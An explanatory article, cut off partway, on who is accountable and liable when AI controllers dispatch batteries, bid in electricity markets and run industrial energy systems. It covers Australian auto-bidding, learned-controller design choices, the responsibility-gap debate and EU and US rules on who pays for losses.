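# Who is accountable when an AI system runs energy infrastructure and makes economic decisions on its own

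## What does an AI system running energy infrastructure decide?

AI systems forecast electricity demand, offer power for sale, schedule batteries and adjust industrial equipment, some without a person approving each action. An AI system that itself sends commands to energy equipment or submits bids for it in a market is an *AI operator*. A program that only gives a person forecasts or recommendations is an adviser, however sophisticated its model. The difference matters because an energy decision has financial consequences within minutes, and not only for the company that owns the equipment. A bad decision can also cut off a business's power or raise the price for everyone who buys electricity in that hour.

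An AI operator mostly decides how many megawatts to produce, store or hold back in each five- or fifteen-minute interval, and at what price to offer them. These decisions can harm strangers because of the way a power grid works.

### How a grid stays in balance

The wires of an electricity network store almost no energy, so production has to match consumption at every moment. Too little production lowers the frequency of the alternating current, and too much raises it. The frequency should stay close to 50 hertz in Europe and Australia and 60 hertz in North America. If it strays far enough, protective equipment disconnects generators or customers, and a local shortage can grow into a blackout.

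*Dispatch* means deciding which plants and batteries produce, store or stop at each moment, and how much. Power, the rate at which energy is delivered, is measured in megawatts (MW), and energy in megawatt-hours (MWh). A 100 MW / 200 MWh battery can therefore run at full output for two hours.

In Europe, markets match most electricity supply and demand in advance. In the day-ahead market, companies buy and sell electricity for each hour or quarter-hour of the next day. The intraday market lets them correct those positions as forecasts change, until shortly before delivery. The grid operator, which keeps the network in balance and within its limits, closes any remaining gap in the balancing market by paying some units to produce more or less. Afterwards, in what is called imbalance settlement, a seller that delivered less than it sold pays for the difference at the imbalance price. When the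 whole system is short of electricity, that price can be many times the day-ahead price.

In Australia's National Electricity Market, the source of much of the public evidence on automated trading, the market operator, AEMO, chooses the cheapest workable combination of offers every five minutes. As Modo Energy's *Rebidding in the NEM* (2025) explains, bidders divide each unit's capacity among ten price bands, which they set themselves, and may revise the bid until the five-minute interval begins. Traders call this revision a rebid.

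Grids also need *reserves*, capacity that earns money for standing ready to correct the frequency within seconds or minutes. A battery can sell energy and reserve at the same time, but selling one can limit how much it can provide of the other. The Australian Energy Regulator's (AER) *Significant electricity prices April to June 2026* (2026) describes an example from 20 April, when a line outage forced Queensland to supply its own reserves. At 5.30 pm the Western Downs battery was delivering 255.57 MW of energy. Above 255 MW it could not technically provide the fastest kind of reserve, so an excess of 0.57 MW took 122 MW of cheap reserve out of the market. A second battery dropped out for the same reason. AEMO then needed 23 MW from an expensive offer, and the price for those five minutes reached AU$15,800 per MW, compared with less than AU$2 in the rest of the half-hour. The event cost AU$237,000.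 It did not require AI, but it shows that a small dispatch decision can have a large economic effect.

### Who takes part

The *asset owner* owns the power plant, battery or other equipment. The *vendor* supplies the AI operator. The *model developer*, which may be the vendor or a firm further up the supply chain, builds the forecasting or control model inside the AI operator. The *market operator* runs the auctions and calculates who owes what. In Australia, AEMO does this and also manages the power system in real time, while elsewhere two bodies may split these jobs. The *regulator* enforces the rules.

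A single battery can involve several of these companies. Epic Energy owns the Mannum battery in South Australia, which is also 100 MW / 200 MWh. According to Energy-Storage.news' *South Australia hits AU$20,300/MWh price cap twice in one evening*, Habitat Energy optimises the battery's trading with software called Evolve, and a subsidiary of Canadian Solar supplied the hardware. The same article lists the nearby Templers battery under a company called ZEBRE, but the AER's account of that evening attributes the battery's bids to Zen Energy.

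In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (2025), Stewart, Yockey and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory observe that large US utilities can test AI tools on their own testbeds, while small ones tend to buy finished products and often cannot get the supplier to change them. The company that uses an AI operator may therefore have had little say in how it works.

### Four kinds of automation

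People use the word "AI" for quite different programs, and how easily anyone can explain afterwards why a battery charged or discharged depends on which kind of program controlled it.

**Fixed rules** are the simplest. An owner might instruct a battery to charge below €20/MWh and discharge above €100/MWh. Many Californian batteries still work in roughly this way, according to an analysis by the vendor Gridmatic described in *'Set it and forget it'* (Bonner, 2026). *California batteries missing out on revenue due to suboptimal bidding strategies* (Bonner, 2026) reports that Gridmatic put the missed revenue at US$98 million, though the company has an interest in the result. Fixed rules do help with accountability, because anyone can read them.

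**Mathematical optimisation** replaces the rule with a calculation. People write down an *objective function*, the formula that states what the program tries to maximise or minimise, together with the physical limits. For a 100 MW / 200 MWh battery planned hour by hour, a bare version is:

maximise Σ pₜ(dₜ − cₜ), subject to eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + ηcₜ − dₜ, 0 ≤ eₜ ≤ 200, 0 ≤ cₜ ≤ 100, 0 ≤ dₜ ≤ 100

Here pₜ is the price in hour t, dₜ and cₜ are the energy discharged and charged, eₜ is the energy in store, and η is the share of charged energy that survives storage. The program finds the best schedule for the prices it receives. Those prices are usually forecasts, so the schedule can be expensive even when the calculation is correct. A common refinement, model predictive control, solves the problem again at each step with new information and carries out only the first part of the plan. *Comparative Evaluation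 of MILP, MPC, and Reinforcement Learning for Commercial Battery Dispatch* (2026) tests one such controller with a very simple forecast, which assumes that the next day will repeat the last.

**Learned controllers** choose actions using a policy, which maps sensor and market data to an action, rather than solving for a schedule. They acquire the policy through reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error usually carried out in a simulator. The reward used in training reflects what the designers wanted, but no line of code contains the reason the controller discharges at 7 pm rather than 8.

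**Agents built on language models** can put together a sequence of steps that nobody wrote down beforehand, while traditional automation selects from actions its designers foresaw. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026), describe a loop in which the model observes a situation, reasons about it, acts by calling software tools or issuing commands, and updates its memory. An early error can carry through to later steps.

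Commercial products mix these kinds. *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), by the battery company Fluence, describes its bidding system, Mosaic, as machine learning that forecasts prices and feeds them into an optimisation with explicit constraints. Fluence considers reinforcement learning impractical for battery bidding because, it says, such models cannot reliably respect limits like the battery's warranty conditions. Fluence is defending its own design, and engineers can place hard limits around a learned controller from outside. Still, the example is a good reason not to assume that every "AI bidder" has taught itself to trade.

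### What runs in 2025 and 2026

Automation has gone furthest in battery trading. The AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) defines auto-bidding as the use of an algorithm that sets one or more parameters of a bid "with little or no human intervention". It finds that auto-bidding now makes up the vast majority of rebids by renewable and battery units. Modo Energy counted 5,000 energy bids a day across the Australian market in 2021 and 30,000 a day in 2025, and attributes the increase to batteries. Energy-Storage.news' *Australia's battery storage fleet triples daily load-shifting as 4.4GW comes online* reports that batteries discharged an average of 359 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 98 MW a year earlier. Fluence reports that Mosaic's worldwide total was 16 GW of wind, solar and storage as of September 2025, though this includes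 contracts as well as units already in operation.

The companies involved dispute that this software acts on its own. Fluence told the regulator that a team of human traders oversees every unit, with someone always on shift, and that the traders set price ranges and risk limits and can place bids by hand. The battery owner Neoen argued in *Updates to the AER's Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026) that no clear line separates manual from automated bidding. Both firms had reason to stress the human role, since they were opposing a new requirement to label automated rebids and, in Neoen's case, external certification as well.

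Fluence says its Mosaic software reads signals from the plant and, where warranted, sends a revised bid every five minutes, a task the company calls nearly impossible without automation. Traders choose the strategy, and the software produces each bid. By this description, Mosaic is an AI operator working inside an *operating envelope*, the limits that people set in advance and within which it may act without approval. People can also tighten those limits. Fluence reports that on volatile days in June 2025, many batteries rebid less often than usual and kept to narrower price ranges, which it interprets as a sign of human traders intervening.

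A battery can earn or lose large sums on such bids in a single evening. On the evening of 21 June 2026, the price in South Australia twice reached the market's cap of AU$20,300/MWh. Energy-Storage.news published estimates from NEMPulse, an open-data dashboard that tracks the batteries. NEMPulse estimated that Mannum, trading through Evolve, earned about AU$151,740, and Torrens Island, which uses Wärtsilä's GEMS software, about AU$107,230. Lake Bonney, which uses Tesla's AutoBidder, lost an estimated AU$14,160 and Templers AU$35,410; both were charging when the price was at its highest.

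These figures can't be used to rank the software, because Mannum entered the event 21.4% full and Templers 4.5% full, and Modo Energy found that the same autobidder can perform very differently at different sites. Charging at the cap is also not always an error. Sahand Karimi, who heads the optimisation firm OptiGrid, offered several explanations in an interview with Heynes (2026), *'Decisions look obvious after the event. They rarely are in real time'*. One is that a battery preparing for a later spike may bid to charge at almost any price, and end up buying at the cap when the spike comes early.

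According to the AER, batteries had offered 759 MW on average in the hour before that evening's high prices. During the high prices, offers ranged from 119 MW to 572 MW as companies withdrew capacity, mostly citing changed forecasts of their batteries' remaining charge. Zen Energy withdrew 111 MW at Templers at 7.01 pm, and the AER lists this among the contributors to the high price at 7.35 pm, when the market needed 66 MW of expensive capacity. The Templers battery then lost money by buying power. Cold weather, very little wind and restricted imports also drove the price up. The AER does not identify which rebids came from software and which from traders. High prices that evening and the following morning added AU$13/MWh to South Australia's average price for the quarter, which was AU$95/MWh.

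The clearest case in plant control is Saudi Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, where several learned controllers from the Japanese firm Yokogawa directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa trained the controllers in a simulator and introduced them in three phases. It also connected them to the plant's existing control system so that the old safety functions still apply, according to Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025). Oilfield Technology's *Aramco and Yokogawa achieve a major milestone* reports first results of 10–15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases), about 5% less electricity, and fewer manual interventions, with a detailed evaluation still under way. Fadhili remains unusual. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) finds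 very few studies of learned controllers in real industrial energy systems, as most of the work has stayed in simulation.

Cooling has better measurements, though few. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials from 2022 with the equipment maker Trane, in which a learned controller cut energy use by 9% and 13% in two commercial buildings. It chose the temperatures and other targets that the ordinary controllers then followed, and it handed control back whenever it had no safe action. For data centres, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites Zhan and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a learned controller achieved savings of 14–21% at a working site.

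The best-known figure in this field, Google's 40% saving from 2016, is older and weaker evidence. It came from a neural network that only made recommendations, and Lazic and colleagues criticised it in 2018 as hard to reproduce. The *Survey* does not count Google's cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) points out that researchers often report how well a model predicts but do not measure the resulting energy saving.

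On the public grid, AI is mostly used for advice. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, names demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance work as the main uses among US utilities, and finds that outputs nobody can audit are limiting wider use. Stewart and colleagues also list line monitoring and fault isolation, where the software sits closer to the equipment. None of the cases documented here has a language-model agent working in a control room. At the French grid operator RTE, Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, connected an agent to a grid simulator, where it worked out what would happen if a given line failed. The agent did not operate the grid, and its designers want humans to explicitly validate critical actions. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that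 the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding more tools of this kind, though this does not show that they are in use.

### Accountability, liability and oversight

Discussions of all these systems conflate accountability, liability and oversight. *Accountability* means having to explain a decision and face consequences for it. *Liability* means having to pay. *Oversight* means being able to intervene before the decision takes effect, or soon enough afterwards to limit the damage.

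Different parts of accountability often fall on different people. An insurer may pay for a loss without having to explain it. A control-room engineer may have the power to stop a machine but owe nothing if it fails. A company's directors may have to answer to a regulator for a bid that caused no measurable loss.

Engineers tend to use "accountability" in a narrower sense. For Al-Refai and colleagues, accountability and auditability are mechanisms for reconstructing an action and assigning it to someone. Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues, in *Being Accountable is Smart* (2024), note that the literature usually breaks accountability down into explainability, auditability and trustworthiness, and they propose a measurable version that links technical risks to responsible parties. Someone can answer for a decision only if it can be traced, but even a perfect log of a bad bid does not determine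 who must answer for it or what should happen to them.

### A battery that keeps its energy

An invented case puts the three ideas to work. A vendor's learned controller runs a 100 MW / 200 MWh battery for the asset owner. It has sold 80 MWh for one evening hour at €90/MWh. When the hour comes, the controller keeps the energy in the battery, because it expects a higher price later in the evening. No person approves the choice. The system turns out to be short of power, and the imbalance price for the hour is €600/MWh. The cash result is:

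- income from the sale: 80 MWh × €90/MWh = €7,200
- charge for the energy not delivered: 80 MWh × €600/MWh = €48,000
- result for the hour: €7,200 − €48,000 = −€40,800

The battery still holds the 80 MWh, so the hour's result leaves out what that energy can earn later. If the battery had delivered it, the owner would have had €7,200 and none of that energy left. To match that, the battery must now sell the energy at €600/MWh or more, ignoring any energy lost in the battery. The hour's loss alone does not show whether the controller decided badly. Keeping the energy was a reasonable bet if the controller had good grounds to expect an imbalance price of €100 and a later price of €300, but a poor one if the data already showed the shortage.

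Meanwhile the grid operator runs short of power and disconnects a factory, which loses €500,000 in production. Other buyers pay more for electricity because supply is scarce.

The case involves three kinds of loss. The *trading loss* of €40,800 arises from the owner's own dealings with the market. The *interruption loss* of €500,000, about twelve times as large, falls on a factory that took no part in the decision. The *price loss* is the extra amount that other buyers pay, even if their supply is never interrupted. It may be a few euros for each buyer but a large sum in total.

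The case description doesn't include how much of the shortage the missing 80 MWh caused. The factory might have kept its power if the battery had delivered. But several causes may have contributed, as in South Australia on 21 June, and in that case the grid operator would have had to disconnect someone anyway.

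## What do people still decide when no one approves each action?

Nobody approved keeping the battery's 80 MWh in storage that evening. But months or years earlier, people had decided what the controller should maximise, which limits it could not cross and which years of market data it would learn from, without knowing on which evening those decisions would matter.

### How a controller learns to act

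At each step, a learned controller's policy converts a *state*, a list of numbers describing the situation, into an *action*. During training, the simulator then returns a *reward*, a numerical score for the result.

Vemula and Gajula (2026), in *Adaptive Reliability Reserves for Residential Battery Fleets*, built such a controller for a simulated fleet of home batteries in Houston. The batteries earn money by trading electricity but must also supply their homes during a power cut. Every 15 minutes, the controller receives 39 numbers, including recent prices, price forecasts, the weather, storm alerts and stored energy. It then sets how strongly the fleet should charge or discharge and how much energy each home should keep in reserve. Its reward is mainly the trading margin minus a penalty for every kilowatt-hour that a home needs but does not get in the first five hours of an outage.

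At first the controller acts more or less at random. After each batch of simulated experience, the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that actions with better results than expected become more likely. Vemula and Gajula trained the controller for about three million steps on two-week periods from 2019 to 2023, then froze the parameters and tested it on other periods. A frozen controller still responds to new prices, but it responds to any given state as it did in the test. An *adaptive* controller also changes after deployment, either continuously or whenever someone retrains it.

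A common mathematical statement of the task appears in *RL2Grid* (2025), by Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, a set of test problems built with grid operators from France, Britain and Germany. Written out, it is:

maximise over π: E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ], subject to E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ τᵢ for every limit i

- π is the policy, and E is the average over everything that might happen while the controller follows it.
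- Σₜ adds up the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.
- sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, and R is the reward.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later steps.
- Cᵢ counts breaches of limit i, such as overloaded lines, and τᵢ is the total that people allow.

Even the choice of the discount factor γ is an economic decision, because it sets how much later consequences count relative to immediate ones. Marchesini and colleagues chose 0.9 with five-minute steps, so a consequence one hour away counts for only 28% as much as an immediate one (0.9¹²). Vemula and Gajula used 0.997 with 15-minute steps, so a consequence a day away still counts for 75% as much (0.997⁹⁶).

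Many algorithms can't handle the limits directly, so they move them into the quantity to be maximised:

E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] − Σᵢ λᵢ ( E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] − τᵢ )

Here λᵢ is the *penalty weight*, which determines how much reward the controller loses for breaching limit i. Some algorithms raise λᵢ automatically for as long as the controller exceeds the limit. In that case people choose how much failure to tolerate, and the algorithm sets the weight accordingly. Often, though, a developer picks a number for λᵢ directly.

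### What people set

The most basic decision people still make is which costs the system counts. *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage* (Chen, Kuo and Ou, 2026) compared several ways of running a simulated 10 MWh battery on New York prices from April to June 2020, when the pandemic had flattened the market. Two of the programs were ordinary planners without machine learning, and both used the same forecasts. In one, a person had left battery wear out of the objective function, so it maximised trading revenue alone and lost US$686 per two-week period once wear was charged at US$10/MWh. The other included that charge in its objective function and earned US$23 per period.

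Penalty weights are often less well justified than their effect warrants. Marchesini and colleagues add up three terms, for keeping the grid running, avoiding overloads and limiting cost. They tried weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and kept those that performed best. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation* (2025) recommends constants that give the parts of the reward, including the penalty for lost supply, the same order of magnitude. This helps training but is unrelated to what a blackout costs. *Feasibility-Aware Energy Management of a Hydrogen-Enabled Community Microgrid* (2026) sets the penalty for unserved energy by hand at A$5/kWh and does not test how the individual weights affect the result.

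A penalty also only discourages an action, while a hard limit sits outside the reward and blocks it. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Assured Autonomy*, writing that "soft penalties are not hard feasibility". Chen and colleagues used two hard limits. A mask removes forbidden actions before the controller chooses, and a later check corrects any that get through. With the mask off, the controller chose a forbidden action about 2,260 times in some 6,700 hourly decisions, and the later check caught them all. With both off, the battery changed its power too fast about 23 times. Writing limits into the training formula does not guarantee that a controller will obey them. On a small test grid, Marchesini and colleagues found that controllers trained with an overload constraint violated it more severely than those trained without it, probably because the task had become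 harder to learn.

People also choose the training data, which can act like a hidden increase in the penalty weight. Vemula and Gajula started half of their proposed training periods near recorded outages. A controller that sees outages more often in training is more likely to learn to hold energy back.

Finally, people decide when to update the model and what happens if it fails. Dai and colleagues want every warning signal to have a predetermined action and a named person who must deal with it. The right fallback depends on the equipment. Many grid controllers fall back on doing nothing. For a battery with 80 MWh already sold, doing nothing means failing to deliver, so a fallback copied from another setting could cause the loss it should prevent.

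### A penalty weight as economic policy

Suppose a controller can sell 1 MWh now for €60 or hold it in reserve. If it sells, there is a 0.2% chance that someone will later go without that energy. The penalty weight is the value the controller uses for 1 MWh of lost supply.

| Value of lost supply | Expected value of holding | Income forgone | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000/MWh | 0.002 × €10,000 = €20 | €60 | Sell |
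| €30,000/MWh | 0.002 × €30,000 = €60 | €60 | Break-even |
| €40,000/MWh | 0.002 × €40,000 = €80 | €60 | Hold |

The person who set the weight at €10,000 decided that customers would bear this risk and the owner would keep the €60. They didn't foresee the evening when the weight mattered, and may have thought of it as a technical setting. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Co-Design and Operation of Chiller and Thermal Energy Storage* (2026) makes the same point about a cooling system, whose controller will not avoid lost cooling unless the penalty exceeds the cost of charging the store.

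The decision also depends on the forecast. At a weight of €10,000/MWh, the controller would hold the energy if the estimated chance were above 0.6%. An owner could therefore defend the weight and blame the forecaster, or defend the forecast and blame whoever set the weight. The two numbers may come from different companies.

A battery controller that only maximises trading income has no term for lost supply. The imbalance price, here €600/MWh, is its only stand-in for the factory's €500,000 loss. That price gave the controller a reason to deliver, but a weak one if it forecast a higher price later. *Structural Alignment for Reliable Industrial AI* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists such stand-ins, along with omitted trade-offs and lost context, among the typical ways in which a formal objective departs from what people intended.

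With a learned controller, the weight determines the outcome less reliably than the table suggests. Vemula and Gajula trained five controllers with a penalty of US$5/kWh (US$5,000/MWh) that differed only in their random seed, the number that starts the random choices in training. Depending on the controller, the battery carried the home through the first five hours, or until power returned if that came sooner, in 31.8% to 96.3% of simulated outages. With a penalty four times as high, the range was almost the same, from 31.1% to 96.3%.

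Someone also has to choose which trained controller to use, and by what standard. Vemula and Gajula picked the one with the best margin in 2024 after subtracting US$20 for each kilowatt-hour unserved in those first five hours. That controller had been trained with a penalty of US$5. Training and selection therefore used different values for lost supply, and the person who approved the controller for use had at least as much influence as the person who set the training penalty.

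### Outside the conditions of training

The selected controller looked excellent on the 2024 data. Vemula and Gajula then tested it on data from Winter Storm Uri, the Texas freeze of February 2021, which they had kept out of its training.

| Reserve policy | Outages covered, 2024 | Outages covered, Uri | Margin during Uri, per home per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep 20% | 75.0% | 90.9% | −US$865 |
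| Charge fully during storm alerts | 85.9% | 100.0% | −US$784 |
| Learned controller | 96.3% | 69.7% | −US$909 |
| Learned controller with forced charging during alerts | 96.3% | 98.0% | −US$785 |

In the storm, the learned controller did worse than a fixed 20% reserve on both reliability and money, and a simple written rule did best on both. An owner who looked only at the 2024 reliability figures would have had good reason to choose the learned controller. The comparison covers one storm, uses county records to estimate which homes lost power, and relies on household demand from 2018, which leaves out Uri's extreme heating load.

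Forced charging made up for the learned controller's shortcomings here, but it depends on a warning before the outage. A nearly empty battery of the slowest type needs up to four hours to charge, and only 8 of 41 large county outages between 2019 and 2025 (19.5%) came after at least four hours of continuous alert.

Experiments on transmission networks show a similar weakness. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) trained controllers on a small simulated grid and then forced a line out of service. Each run lasted up to 200 steps and ended early if the grid collapsed. A plain learned controller lasted 164 steps on average in normal conditions but 50 with a line out, and the most heavily loaded line then reached 121% of its limit.

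Malik then added a safety shield, a program that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and blocks it if a line would overload. With the shield, the same type of controller lasted 158 steps, and the shield blocked about 24 actions per run. In a two-level design, a learned policy chose general moves and the shield checked them. This design lasted all 200 steps, and the shield blocked almost no actions.

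This evidence is limited, since each design had only 20 simulated runs. On a larger grid without the forced outages, the plain controller also lasted all 200 steps. The shield didn't prevent every overload, and the plain controller's peak line loading still averaged 114% with it. A check on the next action can't undo an overload that the outage has already caused.

Disturbances designed to be difficult can have a larger effect. In 35 simulated runs reported in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), a second learned agent disturbed a grid controller, and three measures of the controller's performance fell, on average, below 30% of their undisturbed level. Conditions that look safe can also be dangerous. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), a safety layer had to step in about 1% of the time at normal and high demand, but far more often when demand was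 low.

### When the model or the market changes

Even a frozen controller can become unsuitable as the market changes, a problem engineers call *drift*. In Chen and colleagues' New York data, the average gap between high and low prices within 24 hours fell to 27.8% of its level in the training years, 2018 and 2019. Their learned controller still made a small profit of US$18 per two-week period, though less than the planner that counted wear. Drift doesn't always lead to losses, but someone has to check whether it has.

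*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) separates changes with outside causes, such as seasons or new policies, from changes that a model causes through its own decisions. Batteries can cause the second kind. If many controllers learn to discharge at 7 pm, their combined output lowers the 7 pm price, and the next round of training data shows flatter evening prices, partly because of the batteries. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "model feedback loop" for cases where a model's training data depends on decisions that followed from its earlier predictions. A simulator may leave this effect out. In Vemula and Gajula's simulator, the fleet's trades never affect the market price, so a controller cannot learn from it what happens when a large fleet acts at once.

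Retraining is the usual fix for drift, but it replaces the controller that people tested. If five controllers trained with the same data and the same penalty can differ as much as those in Houston, tests of the old version are weak evidence about a new one trained from scratch. An update that starts from the existing parameters may change the controller less, but only a new test can confirm that. If the controller learns continuously, there may be no fixed version to test.

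People need to decide who may start an update to the AI system, which tests the new version must pass, and how quickly they can restore the old one. Otherwise, the vendor's routine maintenance can change the owner's trading policy without the owner noticing. Later sections cover the legal treatment of learning after deployment.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines of this kind undermine the usual way of holding people responsible. His premise is that responsibility requires control, so a person can fairly answer for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives.

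An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so people can use it to decide who had control. If the machine behaves as described, the user is responsible for the result, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. A learning machine has no such manual, because its behaviour depends on what it encounters in use. Nobody can inspect a neural network and read what it has learned. A machine that learns by trial and error must make errors to improve, so a mistake doesn't necessarily mean that anyone built it badly. People also can't supervise a machine that is too fast for them or has better information than they do.

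Matthias gives an example of a financial loss in which an adaptive lift system leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings to suit the building's traffic. Matthias thought society would not give up such machines, so it would have to either find a new way to deal with these cases or unjustly blame people for things they could not control.

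The battery partly fits this description, because nobody could have predicted that it would hold back 80 MWh in that particular hour and nobody had time to intervene. The spread among the Houston controllers also supports Matthias's argument, since developers who knew the objective, the data and the penalty still could not tell how a controller would behave until they tested it. The argument is weaker for a frozen controller, because people can test it before use and it does not change its own settings afterwards.

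Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a range of views, from fatalists, who think nobody can close the gap, to deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. According to *The Start Button Problem* (2025), no answer to the moral version of the problem is generally accepted.

### Replies to Matthias

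*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the responsibility gap "a mirage". It argues that an optimising system cannot bear responsibility, so it cannot take any away from people. On this view, designers answer for how they built the system, deployers for where they chose to use it, and operators for checking what it does.

This works well for much of the battery case. Anyone who trades electricity knows that imbalance prices jump during shortages, and that a controller free to withhold energy it has sold will sometimes do so at a bad moment, so nobody needed to foresee that particular evening. The vendor could have capped how much sold energy the controller could withhold, and the owner could have insisted on a cap.

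Matthias anticipated part of this objection. He accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but did not think statistics could determine who is responsible for a particular failure. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out an error in one of them. But knowing the likely kinds of error is enough to judge whether someone should have put the machine into use and with what limits.

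That reply fails when those choices were reasonable. Suppose the vendor had tested the controller on past shortages, the owner had set a sensible cap, and the controller still lost money on a sound trade. The machine can't be at fault, but that doesn't mean some person must be. Matthias describes a technician who steers a Mars vehicle from Earth and loses it in a sandstorm. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost. Nobody may be to blame for some trading losses either, which leaves open who should pay for them.

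Another reply treats the outcome as a joint product. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), drawing on the philosopher Sven Nyholm, describes the AI system as the junior member of a partnership with people. It compares this to a robbery in which an adult bears most of the responsibility although a child holds the gun. This approach extends responsibility to developers as well as users, which suits a battery with an owner, a vendor and perhaps a separate forecasting firm. All three helped produce the decision, so none of them can avoid responsibility by pointing out that it did not take the final action itself.

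Sharing control also has a weakness. As *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) explains, a group can be responsible for an outcome even when no single member is. The forecaster's estimate, the vendor's weight and the owner's sales plan may each have been reasonable, but together they left the battery exposed. The paper cites a proof by Braham and van Hees that a voting procedure can avoid both gaps in responsibility and fragmented responsibility only if it lets a single member decide. The proof does not apply directly to a supply chain, but it suggests that the three companies would struggle to divide control and still have one clear party to hold responsible.

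People can also accept responsibility in advance for results they cannot predict. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions a related idea, the philosopher Goetze's "vicarious responsibility", in which someone answers for harm done by a thing they are closely tied to. Before the battery starts trading, the owner could agree to bear every loss, or the vendor could agree to bear losses above a set amount. Such an agreement deals with the €40,800 loss better than the other replies, because nobody has to prove that the bet was foolish or that anyone could have foreseen the loss.

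An advance promise to pay doesn't make anyone blameworthy if nobody acted badly. The philosopher Danaher has described a similar gap in criminal law, where people want to punish someone and no one deserves it. The promise can also make a party pay for choices it didn't control. An owner that bought a finished product, as small utilities tend to, could have to pay for the effects of a penalty weight it had never seen. If only the owner and the vendor are parties to the agreement, it may not help the factory that lost €500,000.

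## Who bears the cost when a decision loses money?

Electricity trading has long included promises to pay for losses regardless of fault. Every company in a European wholesale market must pay for its own imbalances, so it is clear who owes the grid operator for the 80 MWh that the battery kept. It is less clear who ultimately bears the loss, because that company may be able to recover the money from its customers or its vendor.

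### Balance responsibility

Article 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) makes market participants "responsible for the imbalances they cause in the system", a duty lawyers call *balance responsibility*. Each participant either becomes a balance responsible party, which settles imbalances with the grid operator, or delegates that role to another company by contract. Article 5 does not mention fault. The bill is the same whether the imbalance came from a broken inverter, a poor weather forecast or a controller that waited, so nobody has to find out whether anyone instructed the AI, or who.

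The software can't be billed either. The regulation defines a market participant as "a natural or legal person" who trades electricity, generates it or operates storage, and placing orders to trade counts as participating. An AI operator is not a person in law, so the company it trades for is responsible for its orders.

In the battery case, an owner that is its own balance responsible party pays the imbalance charge and bears the whole €40,800 loss. If a trading firm has taken over that role, the firm receives the bill, and its contract with the owner determines who ultimately pays. The SEM Committee, which regulates the wholesale market in Ireland and Northern Ireland, reads Article 5 as also covering companies that act on another participant's behalf (*Information Paper on Balance Responsibility in the SEM*, 2020). A vendor that only licenses its software would therefore owe the grid operator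 nothing, but one that also trades for the owner might have to pay first, even if both vendors supplied the same controller.

The rule can also work in the owner's favour. Suppose the grid had had too much power that hour and the imbalance price had been €20/MWh. The owner would have paid €1,600 out of the €7,200 from its sale and still had the 80 MWh to sell. It would have kept that profit even though it came from luck, so it has little reason to complain when bad luck leads to a loss. The regulation also requires the imbalance price to reflect the real-time value of energy, so the charge is closer to a purchase price than to a fine.

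The owner has duties beyond paying the charge. Article 5 also obliges a balance responsible party to "strive to be balanced" or to help the system balance. A controller that holds back sold energy during a shortage, on the chance of a better price, does neither. The consequences depend on the country. *Electricity Balancing Market*, part of the EU balancing rules that the UK kept in its own law, contains the same duty and leaves the details to terms that grid operators propose. Owners have good reason to read those terms before using a controller whose objective function counts only trading income.

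Governments may exempt a few participants from covering their own imbalances, mainly small renewable plants, some older subsidised ones and demonstration projects for innovative technologies. A first-of-its-kind AI operator might qualify as a demonstration project if the regulator agreed, but only for as long as the demonstration required. A government that grants an exemption must make sure another market participant covers the imbalances.

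### When a utility's customers pay

The owner in the battery case sells into a competitive market and can't make anyone else cover its losses, but many American utilities can. They have a monopoly in their area, and a state commission sets their prices to cover reasonable costs plus a return for shareholders. Suppose such a utility's AI operator empties a battery too early, and the utility has to spend $1 million on replacement power. Customers pay for it through their bills if the commission accepts the cost, and shareholders pay if it doesn't.

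Most commissions decide who bears a loss through *prudence review*, which tests whether a reasonable utility would have acted the same way with the information available at the time. The Commonwealth Court of Pennsylvania (1988) described the test in a dispute over replacement power that the utility PECO had bought during an outage. A commission may interfere only if management abused its discretion, and it must judge this by what management "knew or should have known" when it made the decision.

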